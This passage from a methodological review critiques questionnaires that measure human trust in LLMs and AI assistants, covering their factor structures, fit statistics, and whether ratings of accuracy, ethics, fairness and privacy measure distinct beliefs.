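Before surveying people, De Duro and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate respondents. Each of 160 prompts described an imaginary American by age, sex, education, income and trust in LLMs, and asked for five sets of answers, for 800 in all. The simulation drew attention to one confusing item, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", which expresses both trust and reserve. People and GPT-4 answered it differently, and the team suspects that people responded mainly to the opening clause.

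The simulation is much weaker evidence that the items belong together. The team reports good internal consistency for the simulated answers, but each prompt told GPT-4 how much the imaginary person trusted LLMs. In the published example, the person does not trust LLMs at all. A model given that instruction is likely to give low ratings throughout, so some of the consistency comes from the prompt. The five sets of answers to each prompt also describe the same imaginary person, so the data represent fewer than 800 different people.

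The human survey ran from May to August 2024. Only 521 of the 1,000 respondents had ever used an LLM, and the team used half of these 521 to find the factors and the other half to test them. Three items loaded on both factors, and the team dropped two, including "LLMs perform the tasks mostly with competence and precision, without hallucinations". (Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.) De Duro and colleagues say the remaining items already carry the same information. But their own check had found no redundant items, and no remaining item covers whether an LLM's answers are correct.

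The six surviving items form two factors, which the team calls closeness and reliance. Closeness covers dismay at losing access to an LLM, the belief that LLMs respond caringly to worries about wellbeing, and time spent on improving prompts. Reliance, despite its name, consists of opinions rather than behaviour. It covers the belief that LLMs will not make the respondent's job harder through careless work, the item about having the last word, and a tendency to trust LLMs more than other people.

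The two-factor model fitted very well, with a CFI of 0.995, but the factors correlated at 0.94, so a person's position on one nearly determines their position on the other. Earlier in the analysis, De Duro and colleagues had taken a correlation below 0.85 as confirmation that both factors were worth keeping. They defend the distinction with McAllister's theory and with small differences in how the factors relate to other traits. For example, cognitive flexibility correlated at 0.07 with reliance and had no significant correlation with closeness, but a difference that small is a poor reason to report two scores.

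TILLMI totals also depend partly on experience with LLMs. People who had never used one averaged 7.4, close to the scale's minimum of six, while users averaged 14.6. Some of that gap has little to do with trust, because non-users spend no time on prompts and would not miss the conversations.

Sun, Liu and colleagues found a clearer separation between thought and feeling. They began with 72 candidate items, 63 from existing scales for trust in people, robots and computers, and nine from interviews and focus groups. They surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States to find the factors and another 1,426 to test them, and ended with 22 items. The four-factor model had a CFI of 0.956.

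HAITS measures affective trust with statements such as "AI is my close friend" and "I feel that the AI is a part of me". Its competence trust items include ones on reliability, speed and whether the respondent can trust the information an AI presents. The two factors correlated at 0.59, so many people consider AI competent without feeling attached to it. The difference from TILLMI probably comes largely from the items. Many people who find an assistant useful would never call it a close friend, but someone who works hard on prompts is also likely to think the results are worthwhile.

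It is debatable whether attachment of this kind belongs in a measure of trust. If the bookkeeper used an assistant for every tax return but found the idea of befriending it absurd, her total HAITS score would make her look less trusting than an equally satisfied user who chats with it every evening to relax. HAITS scores also correlated at 0.38 with how addicted to generative AI people felt, so a developer has reason to be careful about treating a higher score as good news.

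### Where honesty and ethics fit

Ullman and Malle devote half of their questionnaire to morality. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, lists the 16 items of the first version in *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). The developers selected them from 62 items.

| Subscale | Items | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Consistent, predictable, reliable, someone you can count on | Performance trust |
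| Capable | Competent, meticulous, skilled, capable | Performance trust |
| Sincere | Authentic, candid, genuine, sincere | Moral trust |
| Ethical | Principled, respectable, has integrity, ethical | Moral trust |

Respondents can also mark an item as not applicable, for example if they think it makes no sense to call a robot vacuum cleaner principled. Without that option, they would have to choose a number, and a researcher could mistake a low rating for moral distrust.

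*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) tested whether the four subscales (reliable, capable, sincere and ethical) capture different things. The 798 participants were each assigned to one of 32 conditions, which combined four scenarios, the four qualities and a change for the better or worse in the robot's behaviour. The changes affected all four subscales, but the results best supported two dimensions, one for reliable and capable and the other for sincere and ethical. Separate scores for performance and moral trust are therefore easier to defend than four separate scores.

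A second version has five subscales: reliable and competent, which belong to performance trust, and ethical, transparent and benevolent, which belong to moral trust. The additions bring the scale closer to the qualities that people discuss in AI ethics. However, according to the HRI Scale Database's entry for the second version (2024), the paper presenting it reports no test of its factors, reliability or validity. The entry refers readers to Ullman's dissertation for much of the information about how the scale was developed.

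HAITS has a factor misleadingly called benevolence and integrity. Four of its five items are about confiding in an AI. They cover whether it would keep the user's concerns to itself, want to listen, refrain from criticising the user in front of others and take the user's worries seriously. The fifth is about whether it would knowingly hurt the user's organisation. The HAITS team took items on emotional trust from a 1982 scale for trust between people, which probably explains why some statements still refer to the AI as "he/she".

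None of the five items covers whether an AI is honest, fair or principled. The item closest to honesty, "The AI is deceptive", belongs to the factor for perceived risk, and the one closest to goodwill, "My needs and desires are very important to AI", belongs to affective trust. A user who suspects that an assistant steers her towards a sponsor's products could still rate it highly on benevolence and integrity because she finds it a discreet and patient listener.

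The correlations between the HAITS factors are consistent with this reading. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.63 with affective trust and 0.66 with competence trust. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with competence trust, 0.46 with benevolence and integrity, and 0.27 with affective trust. Sun, Liu and colleagues report the risk correlations as positive. People who see more risk should trust less, so the researchers presumably reversed the risk ratings. If so, perceived risk is linked much more strongly to doubts about AI's competence than to a lack of attachment to it.

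Researchers can also lose moral items when they shorten a scale. McGrath and colleagues compared the 12 Jian items by how strongly each correlated with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the AI. They kept three items, on which respondents rate how confident they are in the AI, how reliable they find it and how much they can trust it. They dropped the item on integrity and all five on distrust, and they infer that performance comes first when people evaluate trust in AI. However, this method favours general items, because a statement about overall confidence will usually correlate with more of the scale than a statement about one quality.

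Scores on the short form still reflect moral failings. In one study, 180 people read about a virtual assistant that showed high or low integrity and then filled in either the full scale or the short form. Scores on both versions were higher for the assistant with high integrity. In a similar study of 182 people, both versions also distinguished good from bad performance. McGrath and colleagues designed the short form for measuring trust repeatedly without interrupting people's work, and it seems well suited to that. But if scores fell after an update, a developer could not tell from the short form whether users had started to doubt the assistant's answers or its honesty.

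The outcome in these studies was also people's stated intention to use the AI, not their actual use of it. People gave their intentions and trust ratings in the same questionnaire, minutes apart, so we can't infer much from the strong link between them about whether the short form would predict real use.

### Rating all AI, one assistant or one answer

The scales also differ in what respondents rate. TILLMI covers LLMs in general and HAITS covers generative AI, so one respondent may think of ChatGPT at work and another of a companion app. PT-LLM-8 covers only the assistant a person uses most, and TAIGHA only one piece of health advice that the respondent has just read. Mayer and colleagues argue that asking whether someone trusts another party is incomplete without saying what for, and TAIGHA addresses this by specifying the advice.

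Kopka and colleagues' second reason for writing a new scale was their argument, following Schlicker and colleagues, that most existing questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. Yankouskaya and colleagues justified PT-LLM-8 on almost the opposite grounds, arguing that earlier questionnaires measured trust and neglected perceived trustworthiness. Both complaints have some basis, because the Jian scale mixes trust and perceived trustworthiness. For example, "The AI is reliable" states a belief about the system, while "I can trust the AI" states an attitude towards it.

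Most TAIGHA items describe the respondent's own stance, for example "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", but another trust item says that the AI's advice should lead to better health, which is a belief about the advice. The trust and distrust items both include thoughts and feelings, but the team does not score thoughts separately from feelings.

The team used GPT-4.1 to write 60 candidate items, whereas De Duro and colleagues used an LLM to answer items. A program then compared the candidates' meanings and removed near-duplicates and those that did not group consistently with the others, leaving 28. Ten experts judged whether each was relevant to trust or distrust, and the team kept the ten items that at least nine experts approved. Thirty members of the public then confirmed that the wording was clear.

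In the main test, 385 people in the United Kingdom each read one of 27 descriptions of real medical cases and chose between emergency care, a non-urgent appointment and looking after the problem at home. They then read advice from an OpenAI model, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. The advice differed from the first choice of 146 people, so the team could see whether they switched.

Switching correlated at 0.35 with TAIGHA's trust score and at 0.24 with the Jian scale. Kopka and colleagues take this as a sign that a scale for a specific use explains behaviour better than a general one. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the 95% confidence intervals (0.20 to 0.49 and 0.09 to 0.39) overlap considerably. Distrust correlated with switching at only −0.19. Even at a correlation of 0.35, trust scores account for only about 12% of the variation in whether people switched.

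The result is also weaker because participants rated their trust after they had decided whether to follow the advice. Some who switched may have reported more trust to seem consistent, or because switching had increased their trust. Measuring trust after people read the advice but before they chose again would better test whether the score predicts reliance.

### What each scale leaves out

None of these scales covers all five qualities that questionnaires about AI assistants often include: truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. The table lists the content in each scale that is closest to these qualities.

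| Scale | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | Deceptive; reliable | Harmful outcomes | None | None | None |
| Its short form | Reliable | None | None | None | None |
| TILLMI | Careless work, loosely | None | None | None | None |
| HAITS | Trust in the information; deceptive | Harmful outcomes; risky to interact with | None | Keeps confidences | None |
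| MDMT, first version | Sincere; candid | None | None | None | Candid, loosely |
| TAIGHA | Helps with good health decisions | Health risks | None | None | None |

Fairness is missing from every row. Respondents may think of fairness when they rate a robot as ethical or an AI as having integrity, but no item mentions equal treatment or bias. An employer could therefore give a biased program that sorts job applications high ratings on any of the general scales.

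Several of the matches in the table are loose. Neither "reliable" nor "deceptive" refers directly to whether an assistant's facts are correct. The draft of TILLMI had only one direct statement about accuracy, which concerned hallucinations, and the team removed it. HAITS has a closer match, an item on trusting the information an AI presents, but groups it with items on speed and functions.

HAITS and the Jian scale also cover privacy poorly. The HAITS item asks whether an AI would discuss the user's concerns with others, as a friend might, but not what the company does with the conversation. The Jian scale has an item on whether the AI "provides security", but a respondent could take that to mean protection of data, physical safety or a feeling of reassurance.

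The second version of the MDMT adds a transparency subscale but has no separate subscales for fairness or privacy. Researchers who want to study them need to write and test new items, or use a scale such as PT-LLM-8, which has one item for each.

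## Do ratings of accuracy, safety, fairness and privacy measure different things?

PT-LLM-8 has separate items for fairness, privacy and six other qualities, but separate ratings are useful only if they carry different information. If people answer the privacy item with their general opinion of the assistant, a company can learn little from it about whether users worry about what happens to their data. Yankouskaya and colleagues argue for a total score because their factor analysis found a single factor. Their results support reporting a total fairly well, but are much weaker evidence that users have only one opinion of an assistant.

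### From 28 correlations to one factor

All 28 pairs of the eight items correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.55. The lowest correlation was 0.43, between privacy and the use of feedback. Accuracy, fairness and privacy were the most closely correlated group in the table. Accuracy correlated at 0.67 with fairness, the highest of any pair, and at 0.66 with privacy. Yankouskaya and colleagues write in their discussion that accuracy, safety and clear explanations had the closest associations, but the correlations among those three items range from 0.48 to 0.53, below the average.

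The team split the 752 respondents at random into two halves of 376 and searched for factors in the first half. They began with eigenvalues, each of which measures how much of the variance in the ratings one weighted combination of the items captures. Each item contributes one unit of variance, so the eigenvalues of eight items add up to eight. All eight would be close to one if the ratings were unrelated, while the first would be eight and the rest zero if the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. The first eigenvalue was 5.15, or 64% of the total, and the second was 0.67. By a common rule of thumb, a factor with an eigenvalue below one is not worth keeping, because it captures less variance than a single item does.

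Yankouskaya and colleagues also compared their results with random data, using a version of the calculation that gives somewhat lower eigenvalues. The first eigenvalue was 4.75, against an average of 0.60 for random data, and the second was 0.21, against 0.14. More than one random dataset in 20 had a second eigenvalue that high, so the team kept one factor. They also fitted two- and three-factor models but report results only for the one-factor model.

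The scale's Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 adds little to this evidence, because alpha reflects the average correlation and not the pattern. For eight equally spread items with an average correlation of 0.55, the formula given earlier yields

α = 8 × 0.55 / (1 + 7 × 0.55) = 4.40 / 4.85 = 0.91

Four items on competence and four on ethics would have the same average correlation and alpha if they correlated at 0.70 within each group and 0.44 across groups. But the second eigenvalue would be about 1.3, and explaining the answers would take two factors, correlated at 0.63.

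According to *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, internal consistency is necessary but not sufficient for items to measure a single dimension. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* lists, as a common misreading, the belief that alpha indicates a single dimension. *Part II*, an article on the use and misuse of alpha, denies that alpha measures internal consistency at all. It describes alpha as a lower bound on the reliability of a total score and recommends using factor analysis to find groups of items before calculating alpha for each group.

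### How well does one factor fit?

Yankouskaya and colleagues tested the one-factor model on the second half of the sample. The comparative fit index was 0.96, just above the usual minimum of 0.95, and the typical gap between the actual correlations and those the model predicts was only 0.03. The fit was worse on a third index, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which was 0.09. Lower is better, and many researchers want a value below 0.06 or 0.08. RMSEA expresses misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, which are the number of facts to be explained minus the number of values that can be adjusted to explain them.

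The degrees of freedom also show that the team did not test a plain one-factor model on the second half of the sample. Eight items have eight variances and 28 covariances, or 36 values in total. A plain one-factor model estimates 16 parameters, a loading and an unexplained variance for each item, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom. The model for the first half has 20, but the one for the second half has 17, so the team must have added three residual links. Each link lets two items correlate for some reason besides the common factor. The team calls the model "adjusted" and such links substantively justified, but never names the three pairs or gives the justification.

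If a single factor explained all the correlations among the ratings, accuracy and privacy would correlate at the product of their published loadings, 0.75 × 0.66, or about 0.50. Their published correlation is 0.66. The table lists the five pairs with the largest gaps between predicted and published correlations, calculated before rounding.

| Pair of items | Actual correlation | Product of loadings | Gap |
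|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and privacy | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Privacy and fairness | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Explanations and use of feedback | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Safety and legality | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy and fairness | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

The top three are the most likely links, but this check is rough because the correlations come from all 752 respondents and the loadings from half of them. Safety and legality would naturally go together, since much harmful content is also illegal. Explanations and feedback both concern how the assistant responds when a user questions it. The content gives less reason to expect accuracy to be linked more closely to privacy than to performance across topics.

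The order of the items may be part of the reason. Accuracy, privacy and fairness are the first three items in the questionnaire, and explanations and feedback are the sixth and seventh. Neighbouring items correlate at 0.60 on average, compared with 0.54 for all other pairs. Yankouskaya and colleagues do not mention shuffling the items, so some respondents may have carried one answer over to the next.

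The team defends the model's fit by noting that RMSEA tends to be too high in models with few degrees of freedom, and that the other indices were good. They also simulated 2,000 datasets of 376 respondents each from the model and fitted the model to each one. The median RMSEA was 0.06, and 95% of the values were between about 0.05 and 0.08. They place the observed 0.09 near the upper tail of this distribution and conclude that chance could produce it. But 0.09 is above that range, so by their own figures a correct model would produce an RMSEA this high in fewer than one sample in 40.

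The simulation is odd in another way. A standard formula for the index is

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

where χ² measures the total misfit, df is the degrees of freedom and N is the number of respondents. If a model is correct, χ² is on average equal to df, so RMSEA should be zero or close to it. With 17 degrees of freedom and 376 respondents, it should almost always stay below 0.05. A median of 0.06 suggests that the artificial data did not quite follow the model that the team then fitted to them. In the real data χ² was 63.6, nearly four times the degrees of freedom.

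The model fits much worse without the three residual links. When the team removed them and fitted the plain model to the same artificial data, the median RMSEA rose to 0.11 and the comparative fit index fell to 0.91. The team does not report the plain model's fit to the real answers in the second half, but its RMSEA in the first half was 0.098.

None of this rules out a total score. *When Cronbach's alpha does (not) indicate the reliability of domain-specific knowledge tests* points out that one factor can account for most of the differences in people's scores even when a test has several, and PT-LLM-8 looks like such a case. But Yankouskaya and colleagues also appeal to the principle that items share nothing systematic once the common factor is removed, and their own three links between items are exceptions to it.

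### What one item per quality cannot show

In the second half of the sample, the common factor explained 44% of the variance in privacy ratings. The other 56% is partly error and partly real differences in what people think about privacy in particular. If error makes up 20% of the total variance, these differences make up 36%, but if error makes up 50%, they make up only 6%. The questionnaire has one privacy item and respondents answered it once, so there is no way to tell how much of the variance is error.

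Using one item per quality also makes a second factor hard to find. Factor analysis can detect a factor only when at least two items share variance, so it could not have revealed eight separate beliefs. Even a clear and separate opinion about privacy would look like unexplained variance in a single item. The analysis could have revealed broader groups of qualities, such as competence and ethics, but it found no strong sign of them.

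Error also makes correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two items' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of an item's variance that is not error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of item 1 × reliability of item 2)

If the accuracy and privacy items both have a reliability of 0.80, correcting for measurement error raises their correlation from 0.66 to 0.83. If both have a reliability of 0.70, it rises to 0.94, and few researchers would report separate scores for two beliefs that correlate so strongly. The correlation between privacy and the use of feedback rises from 0.43 to only 0.54 or 0.61 under the same assumptions, so many people could still think well of an assistant on one and badly on the other. It would reach 1 only if both items had a reliability of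 about 0.43, which would mean that more than half of the variance in people's answers was measurement error.

Yankouskaya and colleagues could have estimated the reliabilities by asking some respondents the same questions again a week or two later. Without those estimates, the one-factor result could mean either that users have a single opinion, which all eight questions measure imprecisely, or that they have eight opinions that tend to go together.

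A correlation also ignores average levels. If three people rate accuracy at 9, 7 and 5 and privacy at 7, 5 and 3, the correlation is 1, although all three consider the assistant worse at privacy. PT-LLM-8 respondents rated privacy about a point lower than accuracy on average, so as a group they evidently distinguished between the two items, even though those who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. The published spreads and the correlation imply that this gap had a standard deviation of about two points across respondents, so many rated privacy three points lower than accuracy and others rated it higher than accuracy. A company that looked only at the factor analysis would miss both the average gap and how much it varied.

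### Why ratings might rise and fall together

A single strong factor could have at least four explanations, and changes to the study would affect each one differently. The table shows how ratings of different qualities should correlate under each explanation.

| Explanation | Everyone rates the same assistant | Items vary in wording and format | Users learn more about each quality |
|---|---|---|---|
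| Good assistants are good all round | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| Halo effect | Little change | Little change | Little change, or a small fall |
| Shared wording and answering habits | Little change | Fall | Little change |
| Lack of information | Little change | Little change | Fall |

Ratings of different qualities could correlate even if users judged each quality separately and correctly. Respondents rated whichever assistant they used most, and a developer with the staff to make its model accurate may also be good at protecting data. Users of the better products would then give higher ratings on every quality. The less the products differ, the less of the correlation this can explain. Yankouskaya and colleagues do not report results by assistant, but if they recorded which one each person used, they could check whether the correlations shrink among users of a single product.

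The halo effect occurs when a general impression of something influences ratings of its separate qualities. Someone who enjoys an assistant's friendly manner may rate it highly for privacy without thinking about privacy. If the halo effect is strong, news of a data leak should also lower ratings of accuracy. Experiments can test this by changing one quality while keeping the others the same.

Shared wording could have a similar effect even if users had no general impression of the assistant, since a habit of choosing high numbers would raise all eight ratings. Researchers call variation that comes from how questions are asked *shared-method variance*. Adding a few items on other subjects in the same format, such as "I trust my bank will handle my personal data securely", would be an easy way to look for it. If the bank's rating correlated with the assistant's accuracy rating almost as strongly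 as the assistant's privacy rating did, the likely cause would be the format or a general readiness to trust.

Hommel and Arslan, in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, showed that a language model can predict correlations between questionnaire items from their wording, without seeing anyone's answers. Such correlations can still be real, since wording carries meaning and two statements about honesty ought to correlate. But researchers could use these predictions as a baseline to test whether people's answers about assistants contain anything that could not be guessed from reading the questionnaire.

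The last explanation is that users lack information. The bookkeeper can check a tax answer against the official rules, but she cannot see where her clients' figures go. She may base her privacy rating on her accuracy rating, which is fairly reasonable because a company that is careful about facts may also be careful about data. PT-LLM-8 has no "don't know" option, so she has to enter a number. If such guesses cause the correlations, the correlations should be weaker among people who know how their assistant's developer handles data.

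The correlations help only a little in choosing between these explanations. A habit of giving high numbers should raise all 28 by similar amounts, so it cannot easily explain why some are 0.43 and others 0.67. The difference between neighbouring and distant items is also small, at 0.06. Such a habit could still add, say, 0.2 or 0.3 to every correlation.

### What scales with several items per quality find

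A questionnaire with several items for each quality allows a further test, because items on the same quality should correlate more strongly than items on different ones. Researchers often summarise this comparison with the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, which is the average correlation between items on two different qualities divided by the average correlation between items on the same quality. In the earlier four-item example on accuracy and privacy, items correlated at 0.64 within each pair and 0.32 across pairs, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that the two sets of items are in effect measuring the same thing. Many researchers accept a ratio below 0.85 as evidence of discriminant validity, or below 0.90 for conceptually similar qualities. Because item error lowers both averages, the ratio is comparable to a correlation corrected for unreliability.

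Üstün, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in AI*, developed a 21-item scale for distance learners at Anadolu University in Türkiye. They began with 47 candidate items in eight dimensions. Thirteen experts cut the list to 30 items, and factor analysis of answers from 412 students reduced it to 23. After a test on another 307 students, 21 items remained, grouped into five factors: justice, benefit and usability, trust in the answers, ethics and data privacy, and anthropomorphism (how humanlike the AI seems). The five-factor model fitted acceptably, with a comparative fit index of 0.95 and an RMSEA of 0.06.

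The team found five factors, but all 21 items together had an alpha of 0.94, higher than that of PT-LLM-8. The general pattern is fairly similar to that of PT-LLM-8. In the exploratory analysis, the first factor explained 42% of the variance, and each of the others explained between 4% and 6%.

The factor for trust in the answers is the closest to accuracy because it includes items on error rates and consistency. Its ratio was 0.67 with justice, which covers bias and equal treatment, and 0.79 with ethics and data privacy. The ratio between justice and the ethics and data privacy factor was 0.64. These students seem to have separated fairness from accuracy more clearly than PT-LLM-8 respondents did. The PT-LLM-8 ratings of fairness and accuracy correlated at 0.67 before correction for measurement error, and the corrected correlation would be 0.84 if both items had a reliability of 0.80. The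 comparison is only suggestive because the two studies differ in country, language and response format.

The scale has no factor for safety and does not separate ethics from privacy. Its three items on ethics and privacy cover whether AI follows ethical principles, whether it avoids misusing user data and whether the data it uses raise privacy concerns. The first two had loadings of 0.85. The third, the only unfavourable one, had a loading of 0.50, just enough to keep it. The team kept two more unfavourable items, on ethical concerns and unexpected outcomes, after the first analysis but later dropped them because their loadings were slightly below 0.50. As with the Jian scale, it is hard to separate the effect of these items' content from that of their unfavourable wording.

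Üstün and colleagues also added three residual links to their model, but they name the linked pairs of items, so readers can judge whether the links are reasonable, which they can't do for PT-LLM-8. The items in each pair belong to the same factor and overlap in content. For example, one pair covers whether AI has the functions the student needs and whether it helps when needed.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether benevolence, integrity and competence are separate, using an 11-item scale covering all three that Choung and colleagues published in 2023. The 403 American participants read a short description of a new chatbot and rated it before talking to it. Models with two and three factors fitted almost equally well, but in the three-factor model benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966. Their items typically loaded at 0.81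 and 0.90 respectively, so each of these factors was more closely related to the other than to its own items. Liu and colleagues merged the two into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust", as Choung and colleagues had done.

The chatbot's stated origin also affected the two remaining scores differently. Half the participants read that the chatbot came from an American company and half that it came from a Chinese one. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation and had no detectable effect on functionality trust. A strong halo effect would have lowered both. But the effect was small, and people who have read only a paragraph about a chatbot may judge it differently from people who use one daily. Comparing two factors with three doesn't test whether two are better than one, so the label's different effects are more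 useful evidence for measuring competence separately.

Ratings of benevolence and integrity do not always rise together. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post and had them rate its ability, integrity and benevolence separately. Participants who found the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three. Among those who found it equally intelligent, people who saw it as more humanlike rated it as more benevolent, but not reliably as more able or principled. These results suggest that combining the three ratings into one score could hide this difference. They are correlations between answers in one questionnaire, so they do not show that a humanlike manner makes an assistant seem kind.

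People who think an AI shares their values also tend to think it works well, whatever the reason, so judgements about values aren't purely moral either. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that two factors of perceived alignment correlated with total trust at 0.64 and 0.60 among 225 people. One of these factors was most closely related to the part of the trust scale on reliability and competence, at 0.67.

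The usual thresholds for discriminant validity can make such results look more clear-cut than they are. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, the ratio between anthropomorphism and trust was 0.87, which passes the 0.90 threshold but fails the 0.85 one. The researchers therefore ran a second test, forcing the correlation between the two factors to be exactly 1. The fit became significantly worse, so the factors were not identical. However, nearly identical factors can also pass this test, because in a large enough sample even a correlation of 0.97 would differ significantly from 1. The four factors in HAITS are more distinct. Sun, Liu and colleagues report no ratio above 0.70 between any two of them, but those factors do not separate accuracy from fairness or safety.

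### Two designs that could decide the question

A *bifactor model* would show how much people's ratings reflect one general opinion and how much they reflect separate opinions of each quality. Each item has a loading on a general factor and another on a factor for its own quality. Suppose a questionnaire had three items each on accuracy, safety, fairness and privacy, and every item had a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and 0.4 on its own. The general factor would then account for 49% of each item's variance (0.7 squared) and the factor for its quality for 16% (0.4 squared), leaving 35% as error.

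The shares change when researchers add items up, because variance that the items have in common grows faster than the rest. In the total of all 12 items, the general factor would account for 88% of the variance, the four specific factors for 7% and error for 5%. In the sum of the three privacy items, the general factor would account for 64%, views on privacy for 21% and error for 15%. The total would therefore mostly measure one thing, while the privacy score would contain information that the total loses. Researchers cannot do this analysis with PT-LLM-8, because it has only one item per quality and they cannot separate the 16% specific to that quality from the 35% due to error.

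Researchers still can't tell from a bifactor model where the general factor comes from, because the loadings would look the same whether the source was a considered overall judgement, a halo effect or a habit of choosing high numbers. A *multitrait–multimethod study* deals with part of this problem by measuring several qualities in several ways. For example, participants could rate an assistant's accuracy and privacy from 0 to 10, and also estimate how many of its next 100 answers will contain a factual error and how many of 100 users will have their private data exposed. Researchers would reverse the estimates so that higher numbers are always better.

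Comparing ratings of one quality with estimates of another can show whether people distinguish between the two. Suppose accuracy and privacy ratings correlate at 0.66, and each correlates at 0.60 with estimates of the same quality. If accuracy ratings correlate at only 0.25 with privacy estimates, much of the 0.66 comes from the rating format, and people do distinguish between the qualities. If they correlate at 0.55, changing the method has made little difference, and people who think an assistant is accurate do tend to think it protects their data.

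Even with that result, researchers could not tell whether the correlation came from a halo effect or from products being good or bad overall, because a person's general impression can affect their estimates as well as their ratings. Researchers would also need to have all participants use and rate the same assistant, to rule out differences between products as the cause.

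## Can users trust an assistant's accuracy while doubting its ethics?

Some users may consider an assistant accurate but doubt its ethics, even if ratings of the two usually rise and fall together. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked 48,340 people in 47 countries about the two separately. One set of statements covered technical ability, including whether AI systems produce accurate and reliable output and provide a helpful service. The other covered safe and ethical use, including whether AI systems are safe, secure and ethically sound, for example because they are fair, do no harm and uphold privacy rights.

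More people at least somewhat agreed about technical ability (65%) than about safe and ethical use (52%). At least 13% must therefore have agreed about ability but not about ethics. The share could be as high as 48% if everyone who did not agree about ethics agreed about ability. Some of these people were probably neutral about ethics rather than doubtful.

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), the team's summary, reports that people in all 47 countries rated AI systems higher on ability than on ethics. In Finland, half the respondents thought AI systems provide a helpful service, but only a third thought them safe and secure to use. In Egypt, the figures were 83% and 72%. On the two ratings combined, 69% of people in emerging economies found AI trustworthy, compared with 52% in advanced economies. The combined figures do not show whether the gap between ability and ethics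 is also smaller in emerging economies. Finland and Egypt fit that pattern, but two countries are too few to establish it.

These answers concern AI systems in general. Each respondent answered about just one of AI as a whole, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. Someone who doubted the ethics of "AI" may have been thinking of software that rejects job applicants and have no complaint about ChatGPT. The ethical statements also covered AI's impact on people, so answers to them could reflect worries that have little to do with how any one product behaves.

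People's willingness to depend on AI does not follow the same order as these beliefs. With healthcare AI, 57% were willing to share information, but only 48% were willing to rely on the output. Gillespie and colleagues explain that patients expect to share information as a routine part of getting care, so the gap may not mean that people trust AI with their data more than they trust its answers.

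### A university's chatbot beside ChatGPT

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly by comparing a German university's own chatbot with ChatGPT. It surveyed 526 students and staff at the university. By default, the university's chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time. The two differed mainly in data handling and appearance. The university kept conversations out of model training, processed data within the European Union and restricted access to its internal network. It also put its name and colours on the interface and left out ChatGPT's permanent warning about mistakes.

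The 116 people who regularly used both chatbots rated each on the same five-point scales. The last column of the table shows the average difference between the two chatbots' ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the differences across people.

| Rating | University chatbot | ChatGPT | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy concern | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 |
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
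| Perceived hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 |

On average, people worried less about privacy with the university's chatbot, and they also trusted it more and noticed fewer hallucinations. But they found the two chatbots equally useful, so a favorable view of everything about the university's chatbot does not explain the results.

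Users had little reason to think the university's chatbot was more accurate than ChatGPT. The team gave both systems 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 10,000 questions that tested whether the systems could recognise hallucinations, the university's chatbot was right 72% of the time and ChatGPT 70%. Hannig and colleagues suggest that the university's branding and the missing warning made users less alert to errors.

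Another explanation is that people used the two chatbots for different things. They used the university's chatbot mostly for work and study, but used ChatGPT about as much for private purposes as for work and study. The researchers told them to answer with work or study in mind, but a false answer about a holiday, for example, could still have affected how they rated ChatGPT. The order may also have mattered, since everyone rated the university's chatbot first.

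The higher trust rating for the university's chatbot may not mean that users thought its answers were more accurate. The rating averages four items, on trust in general, ability, integrity and benevolence, so better data handling alone could have raised it. The difference in trust also disappeared when the team compared 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT, though the differences in privacy concern and perceived hallucinations remained. People who trusted the university more also trusted both chatbots more, but the gap between the two chatbots was about the same, which suggests that the university's reputation wasn't responsible for the extra trust.

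### What separation and spillover would look like

An experiment can show more than this comparison because the researcher controls which quality changes. Suppose 400 people ask an AI assistant tax questions, with 100 people using each of four versions. Two versions answer correctly and two make obvious mistakes. In each pair, one version deletes conversations and the other's developer sells them to advertisers. Participants are told which policy applies to their version, then rate its accuracy and privacy from 0 to 10. The table shows three sets of invented average ratings, with accuracy first and privacy second.

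| Version | Full separation | Partial spillover | Pure halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, private | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 |
| Accurate, not private | 8 and 4 | 7 and 4 | 6 and 6 |
| Inaccurate, private | 4 and 8 | 4 and 7 | 6 and 6 |
| Inaccurate, not private | 4 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The size of the spillover is

spillover = change in the rating of the other quality / change in the rating of the altered quality

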